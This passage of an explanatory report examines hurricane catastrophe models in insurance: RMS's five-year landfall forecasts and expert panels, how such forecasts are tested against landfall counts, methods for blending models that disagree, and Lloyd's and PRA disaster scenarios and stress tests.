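EQECAT's increase stayed between 35% and 37%, so all three firms had similar numbers in 2006. Their agreement is weaker support for those numbers than it looks, because the firms relied on the same short record, and Elsner and Emanuel, half of RMS's panel, had also reviewed AIR's method.

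### The $82 billion gap

According to St. John, insurers and reinsurers began raising their own loss estimates by 30% to 40% six months before RMS released its model in May 2006, using figures from RMS's promotional material. At least half a dozen reinsurers were pricing contracts on the new numbers by January 2006. State Farm added $1.5 billion to its estimate of potential hurricane losses and therefore needed more reinsurance, which led to a 47% rate increase for its Florida customers.

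St. John's figure of $82 billion is the extra capital the industry would have needed to pass the solvency test of the rating agency A.M. Best, which had adopted the five-year forecast in December 2005. Insurers did not lose this money, but many responded to the shortfall by raising rates and canceling policies.

The forecast was only one reason that prices rose. St. John acknowledges that Floridians would have paid more after Katrina even without it. Her wider investigation, which won a Pulitzer Prize (The Pulitzer Prizes, 2011), found that several Bermuda reinsurers had held back cover in 2006 to get better prices. The average price of reinsurance in Florida rose from $9.90 to $20 per $100 of cover, more than a 40% rise in expected losses would explain by itself.

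### Later panels and the 39 models

RMS held a new elicitation each year until 2008. The second panel, in October 2006, had seven members and met for a full day. Emanuel, Knutson and Saunders returned, but Elsner did not. The second panel's results were within 1% or 2% of the first panel's on most measures. After a third panel in 2007, RMS again left its rates unchanged, according to PropertyCasualty360's *RMS estimates hurricane activity rates to be above average for 2008-12* (2007).

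By then RMS had changed its method, as Coughlin, Laepple and colleagues describe in *Interannual Predictions of Landfalling Atlantic Hurricanes* (2008). Its staff built many statistical models of landfall frequency, and the experts decided how much weight to give each. In October 2008 seven scientists met in Miami Beach, where each had 30 tiddlywinks to distribute among 39 models.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who studies disaster losses, was one of the seven scientists on the panel. He thought most of the models gave frequencies that were too high. Afterward he had a random number generator distribute the counters, and the result nearly matched the panel's. Pielke concluded that a group of monkeys would have done as well. Scattering 210 counters at random over 39 models gives each about five, so the weighted average is close to the plain average of all the models. The experiment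 suggests that RMS largely determined the answer when it chose the models, though it does not show that the scientists knew nothing. In one published set of 20 RMS models, the forecasts ranged from about 8% below the long-run average to 43% above it.

RMS said the panel could have chosen the long-run average, but Pielke told St. John that the organizers had strongly discouraged that choice. Pielke also saw at least the appearance of a conflict of interest, because many of RMS's customers could charge more when its forecasts were high.

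The 2008 panel's average for major landfalls was 0.8 a year, down from 0.9. The rate fell by only 11%, while its excess over the long-run average fell by about a third. St. John writes that the risk fell by a third, but that is true only of the excess. RMS gave clients the lower figure in April 2009, too late for many of that year's reinsurance contracts. Underwriters had quickly adopted the earlier forecast, which raised prices, but a broker told St. John that many of them "set aside" the reduction.

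### Clark's scorecard

After leaving AIR, Clark compared the near-term models' predictions with what hurricanes cost insurers. Her new consultancy competed with the established modelers. Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co* reports the totals for 2006 to 2010.

| Source of the figure | Insured losses, 2006–2010 ($ billion) | Multiple of actual losses |
|---|---|---|
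| AIR | 60.4 | 4.0 |
| EQECAT | 68.2 | 4.5 |
| RMS | 67.2 | 4.4 |
| Long-run average | 50.0 | 3.3 |
| Actual | 15.2 | 1.0 |

Clark calculated the predictions herself by applying each firm's published percentage increase to an average of $10 billion a year. RMS's figure was $52 billion too high. The long-run average was also too high, by $34.8 billion, so about two thirds of RMS's error came from an unusually quiet period.

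Her landfall predictions are less reliable. In the 2009 review she multiplied the long-run rate of 1.7 landfalls a year by each firm's increase in losses, which gave 2.4 for RMS. But she acknowledged that part of that increase came from stronger storms, and the RMS panel's actual rate was 2.1.

David Smith of EQECAT objected to Clark's choice of years. He told PropertyCasualty360 that losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010 but about $15 billion from 2004 to 2010, compared with the $12 billion to $13 billion that the models predicted. The longer period isn't a fair test, however, because the losses of 2004 and 2005 prompted the forecasts.

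### Can five years test a rate?

RMS replied that Clark had misunderstood the models, which estimate the average number of landfalls a year and do not predict how many hurricanes will strike in a particular five-year period. This is a reasonable objection to St. John's statement that the model predicted at least 11 landfalls by the end of 2010. The panel's rate gives an average of 10.5 over the five years, but the actual number could easily be three higher or lower.

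But a rate also implies a probability for every possible count, so the actual count is evidence about the rate. NOAA recorded one U.S. hurricane landfall in 2007, three in 2008, and none in 2006, 2009 or 2010. The table gives the Poisson probabilities for those four landfalls.

| Yearly rate | Average in five years | Chance of exactly 4 | Chance of 4 or fewer | Odds favoring the long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
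| 1.7 (long-run) | 8.5 | 4.4% | 7.4% | – |
| 2.04 (20% higher) | 10.2 | 1.7% | 2.6% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 2.1 (RMS panel) | 10.5 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 2.3 (35% higher) | 11.5 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 5.9 to 1 |

The last column is the chance of exactly four landfalls at the long-run rate divided by the chance at the higher rate. None of the four was a major hurricane, and counting major and weaker storms separately raises the odds against the panel's rates to about 4 to 1. The evidence against them is somewhat weaker if hurricanes cluster in some years more than expected under a Poisson distribution.

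Someone who was 80% confident in the panel's rate in 2006, with the long-run rate as the only alternative, should still have been 56% confident in it after four landfalls. RMS was right that one quiet period could not refute its forecast, but the period was evidence against it. Muir-Wood had a better case in *RMS Response to Forecast Evaluation* (in Pielke 2007), where he wrote that nobody could draw conclusions from the first two seasons. Their single landfall favored the long-run rate by only 1.8 to 1.

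Most periods would provide less evidence than this unusually quiet one. If the true rate were either 1.7 or 2.1, the evidence would take about 70 years on average to favor the correct one by 20 to 1. Pielke warned that users could be misled long before then. With so many forecasts, some will beat the long-run average by luck, and insurers will tend to trust whichever did so most recently.

### Landfalls and forecasts since 2010

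The Bermuda panel had expected high activity to last at least another 10 to 15 years. The landfalls below follow the National Hurricane Center's classifications, so they exclude Sandy, which was no longer officially a hurricane when it came ashore in 2012.

| Period | US hurricane landfalls | Expected at 1.7 a year | Expected at 2.1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 4 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| 2011–2015 | 3 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
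| 2016–2020 | 15 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| 2021–2025 | 10 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| 2026 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The 33 landfalls in 21 seasons average 1.6 a year, close to the long-run rate, but they came very unevenly. If the rate had been constant, there would have been less than a 1% chance of the four five-year totals differing this much. The choice of starting year may exaggerate the pattern, but the pattern supports RMS's premise that landfall frequency changes from one group of years to the next. It does not show that those changes can be forecast. The first ten years after the panel met had only seven landfalls, fewer than half the long-run number.

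Recent seasons also show that U.S. landfalls only loosely follow Atlantic hurricane activity. Five hurricanes struck the United States in 2024, which had happened in only six earlier years, according to Moody's *2025 North Atlantic Hurricane Season* (2025). Farney and Terwey (2026) report that the Atlantic produced five hurricanes in 2025, four of them major, and that none struck the United States. In 2026, during a very strong El Niño, the Atlantic produced only one hurricane, Isaias. It struck Florida near Destin on October 9 as a Category 2 hurricane, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026).

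RMS skipped its expert review after the quiet 2009 season, and by late 2010 it had dropped the expert panel from its method. The forecast's increase in modeled losses had already fallen to 25%. RMS later returned to long-run rates as the base case for hurricane catastrophe bonds, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *RMS resets to long-term base case for hurricane bonds*. Reinsurers were slower to give up the higher rates. Murnane wrote in *Variability in Atlantic hurricanes*, around the 2012 season, that they often still preferred models that assumed above-average landfalls.

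Moody's now owns RMS, and the current version of its hurricane model includes both long-term and medium-term rates, Reinsurance News reports. Insurers can therefore still choose between them.

### Better ways to question experts

RMS did not test whether the members of its first panel were good at this kind of forecast. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe a method that includes such a test. Besides the questions of interest, experts answer calibration questions from their own field, for which the true values are known or soon will be. The analyst scores each expert on statistical accuracy, meaning how well the stated probabilities match the true values, and on how informative the answers are. Experts with better scores get more weight.

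Suppose an expert gives a range for each of ten quantities and is 90% sure that each range contains the true value. If five of the ranges miss, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because someone whose 90% ranges were accurate would miss five or more only about once in 600 tries. An equally weighted average would give this expert as much influence as anyone else. One of the averages that RMS tried in 2005 could have given such an expert even more, because it favored experts whose own estimates varied less, whether or not they were accurate. However, all the averages RMS tried were within a few percent of one another.

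Calibration questions would have been hard to write for the Bermuda panel. The members already knew the landfall record, and a question about the next five years would take five years to score. RMS could have asked about the rest of the season or about storms in other oceans, but skill at those questions might not carry over to forecasting five-year landfall rates.

Morgan warns in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* against using elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. He adds in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* that on some topics nobody knows enough to make informed predictions. Five-year landfall rates may be such a topic. If so, a larger panel with better scoring would still have had little basis for a forecast, and RMS could have learned more by asking the scientists whether they could predict landfalls at all.

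## Combining models that disagree

In early 2011 RMS released version 11 of its US hurricane model. The company did not change the long-run frequency of landfalls, but many insurers' modeled losses changed sharply. RMS told Louisiana officials that the average annual loss for the same insured property in the state rose 50%, from $710 million in the old version to $1,066 million in the new one (Louisiana Property and Casualty Insurance Commission, *Full Commission Meeting*, 2011).

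| State | Homes, old version ($ million a year) | Homes, new version ($ million a year) | Change for homes | Change for commercial property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 691 | 1,213 | +76% | +89% |
| Louisiana | 453 | 643 | +42% | +66% |
| Georgia | 70 | 118 | +67% | +85% |
| Mississippi | 155 | 150 | -3% | -14% |
| Florida | 4,528 | 4,034 | -11% | +2% |
| Alabama | 244 | 162 | -34% | -27% |

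The main cause in Louisiana was a new calculation of how hurricanes weaken over land. RMS had used a physical weather model to simulate more than 1,000 years of landfalls, which gave it about 40 times as many storms as the historical record. The new version had stronger winds inland and, in some places, weaker winds on the coast. "Basically, this makes Ohio a coastal state," a reinsurance broker said in PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Cat Model Revision Ignites a Windstorm* (2011). The old version gave the inland winds of Hurricane Ike in 2008 a return period of more than 500 years, which RMS considered unreasonable. Claims from Ike also led the company to raise its damage estimates for commercial buildings.

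Results for individual insurers ranged from a 50% decrease to an increase of almost 350%. AIR's update the year before had also changed insurers' average annual losses, with results ranging from a 21% decrease to a 62% increase, according to Guy Carpenter.

The size of the change depended on the settings. Guy Carpenter's *RMS Hurricane Model Update* (2011) put the rise in the 1-in-100-year loss at 20% to 25%. Nakada (2011), in *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS*, put it at about 50% for the whole industry. Liberty Mutual Reinsurance's *Implementation of Model change and On Going Issues* (2012) gives 51% with full storm surge damage and RMS's medium-term hurricane forecast included. For Florida, RMS's table shows an 11% fall for homes, but Insurance Journal's *Florida Approves RMS Hurricane Model* (2011) cites the company as reporting a 6.5% rise in the state's expected losses.

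The rating agency Standard & Poor's put 17 catastrophe bonds under review because of the new version, according to Insurance Journal's *S&P Puts 17 Cat Bonds on CreditWatch/Negative Due to RMS Model Change* (2011), and later downgraded 11. The agency did not ask RMS to reassess bonds that AIR had modeled, so two identical bonds could have different ratings. Nakada, who worked for RMS, found that bonds still traded at their old prices although the new version had roughly doubled their expected losses. Investors seemed to trust the models to rank bonds by risk, but not to estimate how risky they were.

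### Four models of the same Texas property

Different firms' models also estimate different losses for the same buildings. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* (2026) compares four models on the 292,858 structures the association insured in November 2025. The losses below are yearly totals from hurricanes and thunderstorms, in billions of dollars, and use each firm's near-term storm frequency.

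| Return period | RMS | Verisk | Impact Forecasting | Cotality | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.95 | 2.15 | 1.60 | 1.59 | 1.35 |
| 50 years | 4.20 | 4.91 | 3.56 | 3.54 | 1.39 |
| 100 years | 6.79 | 8.51 | 5.82 | 5.88 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 years | 20.98 | 22.40 | 15.91 | 14.61 | 1.53 |

Impact Forecasting's 1-in-100-year loss is roughly a 1-in-62-year loss in Verisk's model. The association must have enough funding for a 1-in-50-year season, so the choice between Verisk and Cotality changes the required funding by almost $1.4 billion.

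The five-year forecasts explain little of this gap. Switching to long-run frequencies lowers each model's 1-in-100-year loss by only 7% to 9%, and the highest loss is still 44% above the lowest. Frequency assumptions can matter more elsewhere. In 2011, RMS's medium-term forecast raised the estimated rate of major landfalls on Florida's east coast by 61%, while AIR's warm-ocean version raised it by 13%.

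*Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* (Heitfield, 2026) compares seven Florida-approved models. All seven start from the same federal record of storm tracks, but some firms give less weight to older storms. The firms also use different methods to calculate the wind at each property, and different mixtures of claims, engineering and judgment to estimate damage. Heitfield attributes the disagreement mainly to these choices, not to differences in the available data. In the riskiest quarter of ZIP codes, the lowest of the seven estimates was about the same as the average estimate for the next-riskiest quarter.

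Models can also disagree because of gaps in the insurer's own data. If an insurer has not recorded a house's roof type, for example, RMS's model assumes the mix of roofs typical of the area, and another firm's model may make a different assumption.

Models can agree on average losses but disagree about individual buildings. *Model Risk in Physical Risk Models* (Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and Wylie, 2026) compared loss estimates from CoreLogic (now Cotality) and First Street for about 83 million American homes. The two firms' average losses were similar, but for a typical home their estimates differed by $322 a year, about as much as the average loss. The correlation between their estimates was 0.71 for hurricane wind, 0.31 for wildfire and 0.20 for flood.

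### Building a range around the curve

An exceedance curve describes the chance variation from year to year that would remain even if the model were perfect. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the curve is right, and better knowledge could reduce it. The 50% difference between two versions of RMS's model in Louisiana was epistemic, since neither the property nor the storm record had changed much. When an official said RMS had been "off by 50%" the year before, the company declined to call the old version wrong and said it now had more claims data and better science.

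A modeler builds a range around a curve by drawing many combinations of the uncertain inputs from plausible distributions and recalculating the curve for each. The middle 95% of the results at each return period form a 95% range. For example, the landfall record leaves the average storm frequency uncertain by about 20%. If the probability of exceeding a loss falls as the inverse square of the loss, 20% more storms raise the 1-in-100-year loss by about 10%, because √1.2 is about 1.10. A damage estimate that is 30% too low understates the loss by 30%. If the two errors are independent, they combine to give a range of about 32% either way (√(10² + 30²)), nearly all of it from the damage estimate.

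The result depends on which inputs the modeler varies. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Property Catastrophe Model Blending* (2014) compares four firms' estimates of the 1-in-100-year hurricane loss for the same list of Florida homes.

| Firm | 1-in-100-year loss ($ billion) | 95% range ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| AIR | 50.6 | 48.4–52.7 |
| RMS | 47.5 | 25.8–74.5 |
| EQECAT | 56.3 | 17.9–103.2 |
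| Applied Research Associates | 62.1 | 43.0–145.7 |

AIR's range is so narrow that it excludes the other three firms' best estimates. It is about as wide as the sampling error in a 50,000-year simulation, so it probably leaves out most of the uncertainty about the model's assumptions. The narrowest range is not a sign of the best model.

Guy Carpenter's own ranges are much wider. The broker put a nationwide insurer's true loss at between 60% and 190% of the modeled loss, and a local insurer's at between 25% and 430%, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Insurers should use multi-model approach to reduce catastrophe model uncertainty* (2011). If the probability of exceeding a loss falls with the square of its size, a nationwide insurer's modeled 1-in-100-year loss could have a true return period of 28 to 278 years.

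### Two ways to average

Suppose the 1-in-100-year loss is $100 million in model A and $200 million in model B, and an insurer weights the models equally. Severity blending averages the losses at the same return period, which gives $150 million.

Frequency blending averages the probabilities of exceeding the same loss. If both tails fall as the inverse square, the yearly probabilities of a loss above x million dollars are:

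Model A: 1% × (100/x)²

Model B: 1% × (200/x)²

Average: 1% × 25,000/x²

The average equals 1% when x² is 25,000, so the blended 1-in-100-year loss is $158 million. The inverse square is a reasonable approximation for hurricanes. Liberty Mutual Reinsurance noted that when RMS's update raised the 1-in-100-year loss by 50%, the probability of exceeding the old figure rose by 150%. An inverse square would give an increase of 125%.

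Frequency blending is the right calculation for someone who thinks one of the two models is correct but does not know which. The chance of exceeding a given loss is then the average of A's and B's probabilities. Severity blending treats the two losses as imperfect measurements of one true figure, with errors that should partly cancel. That may be a sensible way to estimate the figure, but it does not give the overall chance of a large loss. Frequency blending gives the insurer a 1.1% chance of losing more than $150 million, a return period of 90 years.

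Either frequency or severity blending can give the larger loss, depending on the shapes of the curves being blended. In an example from the Casualty Actuarial Society, frequency blending gives $55.8 million at the 1,000-year return period, and severity blending gives $58.4 million. At 10,000 years, frequency blending gives the larger loss, $191.5 million compared with $173.6 million. Both methods give the same average annual loss.

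An insurer can make a frequency blend by sampling whole simulated years from each model. RMS's *Will it Blend?* (2013) describes a 70/30 blend that takes 7,000 years at random from one model and 3,000 from the other. The insurer can still see which storms caused each loss and apply its reinsurance contracts to them, but the weights must be the same at every return period. Severity blending allows the weights to vary, but the Casualty Actuarial Society (2015) warns that the blended losses can no longer be traced to individual events. A blended loss of $150 million, for example, need not correspond to any simulated storm in either model.

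### What a single curve hides

An insurer that buys enough reinsurance to cover the blended 1-in-100-year loss of $158 million is protected against a 1-in-250-year loss if model A is right, but only a 1-in-62-year loss if model B is right. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one loss above $158 million is 11% under A and 38% under B. The blended curve shows only a 1% yearly chance, which would be the same if both models had put the 1-in-100-year loss at $158 million. The insurer would have less reason to buy extra cover in that case.

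The same problem affects prices. A reinsurer that charges for a 1% chance of paying a claim collects two and a half times its expected losses if model A is right, but only 63% of them if model B is right. Bad luck in one year tends to even out over time and across regions, but a pricing error recurs every year and affects every contract that relies on the same assumption. A reinsurer may therefore want to know whether it could survive if model B is right, whatever weight it gives that model.

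It isn't clear how much insurers charge homeowners for disagreement among models. Heitfield estimates that a typical Florida homeowner would have paid $50 to $90 less a year if the models' disagreement in 2021 had been 10% smaller. Insurers may charge more when they are unsure, or they may pick whichever approved model justifies the highest rate, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues studied 9.5 million policies nationwide and found that premiums were slightly lower where models disagreed more. The insurers in their study seemed to base prices on CoreLogic's estimates and mostly ignore First Street's. The two findings are compatible, because insurers can respond to disagreement among the models they use without responding to disagreement between those models and one they don't use.

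### Blending several models or adjusting one

Guy Carpenter's *Managing Catastrophe Model Uncertainty, Issues and Challenges* (2011) argues for blending because independent errors partly cancel. Blending also reduces the effect of model updates. If two equally weighted models produce the same loss and an update then raises one of those losses by 50%, the severity blend rises by 25%. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund averages results from Verisk and Moody's.

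Latchman (2014), writing for AIR, pointed out that averaging a good model with a poor one can also increase the error. RMS told the Louisiana officials that it strongly discouraged clients from taking a middle figure as the answer. Both firms had an interest in selling their own models, but the objection is sound if an insurer can tell which model is better.

The alternative is to choose one model and correct its faults, which Reinsurance News calls "bending" a model. Many insurers license only one because of the cost. *Catastrophe Model Evaluation* (Aldridge, Jung and Zhu, 2025) gives an example with two wildfire models for new communities on the edge of a city. The insurer prefers the second model, but its rare losses are much larger than the first's. In 19 of its 20 costliest simulated fires, most of the loss comes from two newly built communities. Developers had cleared the land, so the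 model has probably placed too much vegetation around these communities. The insurer therefore reduces the model's losses for the largest fires by 20% to 50%.

A simple average would have kept part of the vegetation error. But the size of the reduction is a judgment, and some of the large losses are real, because the insurer has so many houses in those two places. An insurer that investigates only the results it finds too high will tend to adjust its loss estimates downward. Aldridge and colleagues also warn that a model's total can be accurate because its errors offset each other, for example if it overstates the hazard and understates the damage. Correcting only one of those errors would make the total less accurate.

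The loss record is little help in choosing weights, because a few decades of losses can barely distinguish between models A and B. Equal weights are common because there is no better basis for choosing, as in RMS's first panel of hurricane scientists, but using them means treating the models as equally credible.

### Models that share data and methods

The benefit of averaging models depends on how independent their errors are. If n models have errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n) times that size. Averaging four models halves the error if their errors are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.8, the average still has 92% of a single model's error, and adding more models would not bring it below 89%.

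Nobody knows the true correlation between the models, but there are good reasons to expect it to be high. Guy Carpenter concedes that using several models cannot overcome the limits of the historical record, which it calls the main source of uncertainty. Khanduri, of Tokio Marine Technologies, notes that modelers also adjust their models to match the same past industry losses. He suggests testing them on individual insurers' losses instead. Clark argued in PropertyCasualty360 (2016) that the traditional models all work in essentially the same way, so using several of them is not the same as using several approaches.

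Updates can make models agree without making them independent. According to Jensen's *Understanding the Patterns & Complexity of U.S. Hurricane Model Changes*, AIR in 2010 and RMS in 2011 both used data from recent hurricanes to revise their wind fields, inland weakening, storm frequencies and damage functions. Guy Carpenter expected RMS's inland losses to move closer to AIR's as a result. The firms may have corrected a real error, or they may have drawn the same mistaken lesson from a few storms. Khanduri reports that underwriters who see two models agree often give less credence to a third that differs. If the two share an assumption that the third does not make, those underwriters are counting that assumption twice.

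Erica Thompson, a researcher at University College London, argues more generally in her article for WTW that a model's fit to past data is enough only if no other plausible model would have fitted equally well. On this reasoning, agreement among the existing models is weak evidence about the world, because they are only a few of the many that could fit the record. A model that nobody has built might also fit it and give a very different 1-in-100-year loss. Thompson thinks users also need a reason from outside the models to expect past performance to continue.

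Modelers defend their models on the grounds that they use physics and engineering and test the parts of a model separately. RMS told Louisiana that it had checked version 11 against individual clients' claims and sent it to outside reviewers. One reviewer found that version 11's simulations predicted storm strength over land better than similar models based only on historical data. This is good support for estimates of winds and damage, but much weaker support for estimates of how often the worst hurricanes occur. RMS also pointed out that its 1-in-100-year winds resembled those on a map for building designers. But few places have a century of reliable wind measurements, so the designers' map must depend on modeling too.

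Researchers quoted in INET Oxford's *Preventing insurance industry bankruptcy cascade requires more diverse risk models* warn that many insurers could fail together if they all rely on the same model. Blending models protects a single insurer from one modelling firm's mistakes, but if every insurer used the same blend, they would all be short of capital in the same disaster.

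## Lloyd's disaster scenarios compared with loss probabilities

Insurers can look for losses that would hit many of them at once without first agreeing on how likely those losses are. Lloyd's of London does this by requiring the insurers in its market to estimate the cost of a list of hypothetical disasters, called Realistic Disaster Scenarios.

Lloyd's is a marketplace made up of syndicates, each with its own underwriters and capital, and a central fund can pay policyholders if a syndicate fails. Each syndicate may be able to afford its own share of a disaster while the market as a whole is badly exposed, because many syndicates have insured the same property. Verisk's *Why Lloyd's Underwriters Need to Consider Casualty Disaster Scenarios* traces Lloyd's list of disaster scenarios, which dates from the mid-1990s, to three disasters that caused heavy losses across the market: the explosion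 of the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, Hurricane Andrew, and the Northridge earthquake of 1994. According to Insurance Journal (2004), the main aim of the scenario exercise is to keep Lloyd's secure against accumulations, the insurers' term for many losses from one event or cause.

### What a syndicate reports

Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* divides the scenarios into three sets. All syndicates estimate their losses from the compulsory scenarios, which are events that could affect most of the market. For a set of smaller events, they report only losses above a threshold. Each syndicate also writes two scenarios of its own, Alternative A and B, for dangers particular to its business. Starting with plans for 2027, Lloyd's requires a written description of these two.

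The estimates limit how much business a syndicate can take on. Lloyd's caps the estimated loss from a scenario at a percentage of the syndicate's required capital plus its forecast profit: 80% before reinsurance and 30% after it. A syndicate with £200 million of required capital and £20 million of forecast profit could have an estimated loss of up to £176 million before reinsurance and £66 million after it. If its estimated loss before reinsurance were £176 million, its reinsurers would have to cover at least £110 million. Applying these limits doesn't require knowing the probability of the disaster.

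The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, runs similar exercises. Its 2022 test, which included 21 Lloyd's syndicates, shows how much is specified in advance. *Insurance Stress Test 2022 feedback* (Gerken, 2023) describes a scenario of several US hurricanes, the first making landfall at Tampa, Florida. The estimated loss for the whole insurance market is £155.6 billion, or about $210 billion at the test's exchange rate. Insurers had to consider demand surge and damage in inland states. Each insurer then applied the storms to the properties it insured, its policy terms and its reinsurance.

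Most insurers need a catastrophe model for that last step. In 2004, RMS issued instructions for running the Lloyd's scenarios on its software, which firms managing 80% of the market's capacity had licensed. Using a scenario therefore avoids errors in a model's storm frequencies but not in its damage estimates.

### Two insurers with the same curve

An exceedance curve covers every storm in the event set but combines their probabilities, so a reader cannot tell which storms cause the losses. Suppose insurer A has most of its policies in Miami, and insurer B's are spread along the coast from Texas to North Carolina. One Miami hurricane would cost A $210 million. Any of twenty moderate hurricanes, each striking a different stretch of coast outside Miami, would cost B the same amount. The two insurers' losses from smaller storms are equally large and equally frequent.

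| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Storms that would cost it $210 million | 1 | 20 |
| Yearly chance of each | 1% | 0.05% |
| Yearly chance of losing more than $200 million | 1% | 1% |
| Loss in a Miami scenario | $210 million | $10 million |
| Chance of losing more than $200 million if Miami hurricanes are twice as frequent as modeled | 2% | 1% |

The two insurers have the same average annual loss and the same exceedance curve, and $200 million is a 1-in-100-year loss for both. But A's safety depends on the frequency of one storm. If the modeler has put that frequency at half its true value, A's chance of such a loss over thirty years is 45% instead of 26%. B's chance hardly changes, because the error affects none of its twenty storms. A could also remove most of the danger by selling fewer policies in Miami. Its managers would not learn this from the curve, but they could if they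 thought to list the storms behind it.

The difference matters even more to Lloyd's. Ten syndicates like A would together lose $2.1 billion in one storm, but their ten curves don't show that the losses would coincide.

However, the Miami scenario makes B appear 21 times safer than A, even though B is just as likely to lose $210 million. A fixed list also gives underwriters a reason to move business to places that are not on it, which lowers the reported loss without necessarily lowering the risk. The Alternative A and Alternative B scenarios are a partial remedy, as long as syndicates choose events that would cause them large losses.

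An underwriter cannot set a price from a scenario without estimating how likely it is. In the PRA's 2022 test, insurers had to estimate the cost of a seven-day worldwide outage at a cloud computing provider. The middle half of their estimates of the outage's return period ranged from 50 to 475 years. If such an outage would exhaust £50 million of cover, the reinsurer offering it would need £1 million a year for losses at a return period of 50 years, but only about £105,000 at 475 years.

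### Placing a scenario on the curve

An insurer can combine the two methods by looking up the scenario's loss on its exceedance curve. For the PRA's hurricane scenario, modelers gave the market's loss a return period of 150 years, which applies to any loss at least as large, whatever storms cause it. The exact storms in the scenario are far less likely. An individual insurer's return period can also be very different from the market's. B, for example, might exceed its $10 million loss in Miami every few years.

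The comparison can reveal errors in either the scenario or the model. If specialists regard a scenario as quite plausible but the model gives its loss a return period of 5,000 years, the discrepancy is worth investigating. But the return period comes from the same event set as the model's loss probability curve, so it has the same errors in storm frequency.

Karen Clark proposed a different hybrid after she left AIR. Her method, described in *A Role for Characteristic Event Methodology in Catastrophe Risk Management* (Clark 2012), begins with the storm instead of the loss. For each region, scientists define the winds of 1-in-100-year, 1-in-250-year and 1-in-500-year hurricanes. The insurer then moves each storm along the coast in 10-mile steps and calculates its own loss at each landfall. For Texas, Karen Clark & Company set the 1-in-100-year storm's top winds over land at 167 mph and compared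 the storm to the 1900 Galveston hurricane.

Insurer A's losses would peak around Miami, while B's would be similar along much of the coast. Clark called catastrophe models "blunt tools" and wanted a measure that did not jump whenever a modeler changed the event set. She wrote in Carrier Management (2015) that most companies have informal limits on the losses they will accept, which exceedance curves do not help them manage.

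Artemis reports that, for most companies, the loss from a 1-in-100-year characteristic event is much greater than the 1-in-100-year probable maximum loss. This is because a strike at the worst landfall point is much rarer than a strike somewhere in the region. Suppose a region has 300 miles of coast with thirty equally likely landfall points, and a storm of a given strength has a 1% chance of striking somewhere in it each year. The chance of a strike at the worst point is then 0.033% a year, or 1 in 3,000. Even if landfalls at five neighboring points would do similar damage, that damage has a return period of 600 years.

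The larger figure is therefore not evidence that the probable maximum loss is too low. Artemis' *Catastrophe model gaps an opportunity for reinsurance and ILS* (2015) reports Clark's argument that the probable maximum loss "is not a useful number". An insurer still needs that number, or something like it, to decide how much reinsurance to buy. Characteristic events are more useful for finding where the insurer has too many policies.

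### Counting near misses

Scenario writers can also begin with a disaster that almost happened. A day before Andrew hit, nobody could have ruled out a direct hit on downtown Miami, about 20 miles north of where the storm came ashore. In counterfactual analysis, an analyst lists the changes that could have made a past event worse, then estimates the probability and cost of each.

Suppose the analyst treats Andrew's landfall as uncertain, with a normal distribution centered on the actual place and a standard deviation of 50 miles. The chance of a landfall 10 to 30 miles farther north is then about 15%, so Andrew counts as 0.15 of a direct hit on Miami. If a record of N years contains M storms, and storm j had probability p_j of hitting the city directly, the yearly frequency of direct hits is:

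(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / N

Suppose a simplified 93-year record contains one direct hit. Under the same assumption, that storm had only a 16% chance of landing within 10 miles of the city center. If Andrew adds 0.15 and all other storms add 0.5, the total is 0.81 expected hits, which gives a return period of about 115 years. Counting direct hits gives a similar answer, 93 years, but the count depends entirely on one storm. Without that storm, the count gives a frequency of zero, while the near-miss estimate rises only to about 143 years.

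The probabilities are judgments, and the method is easy to bias. An analyst who imagines how near misses could have been worse, but never how actual disasters could have been avoided, will overestimate the risk. The method adds little for hurricanes, because Clark's 1986 model already spread past landfalls over neighboring stretches of coast, which has much the same effect. Near misses are more valuable for risks that have no event set, because they provide evidence where there are few or no actual losses.

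### The PRA's stress tests of 2022 and 2026

The 2022 test included three natural disasters and three cyberattacks or outages. Gerken reports insurers' capital as a percentage of the amount regulators require. In the table, the return periods for natural disasters are modelers' estimates, and those for cyber events span the middle half of the insurers' own answers.

| Scenario | Return period (years) | Loss before reinsurance (£ billion) | Loss after reinsurance (£ billion) | Capital before and after | Insurers left below 100% |
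|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hurricanes | 150 | 20.4 | 7.2 | 166% → 124% | 5 |
| California earthquake | 250 | 19.9 | 6.1 | 165% → 129% | 4 |
| UK windstorm and flood | 250 | 22.7 | 5.2 | 175% → 151% | 1 |
| Cloud outage | 50–475 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 155% → 135% | 2 |
| Mass data theft | 20–300 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 159% → 143% | 1 |
| Widespread ransomware | 20–160 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 159% → 147% | 1 |

The industry as a whole kept more capital than it needed in all six scenarios, but some firms were weak. After the hurricanes, five insurers fell below their capital requirement, holding 79% of it on average. Seven syndicates had losses, net of reinsurance, of more than 30% of their required capital.

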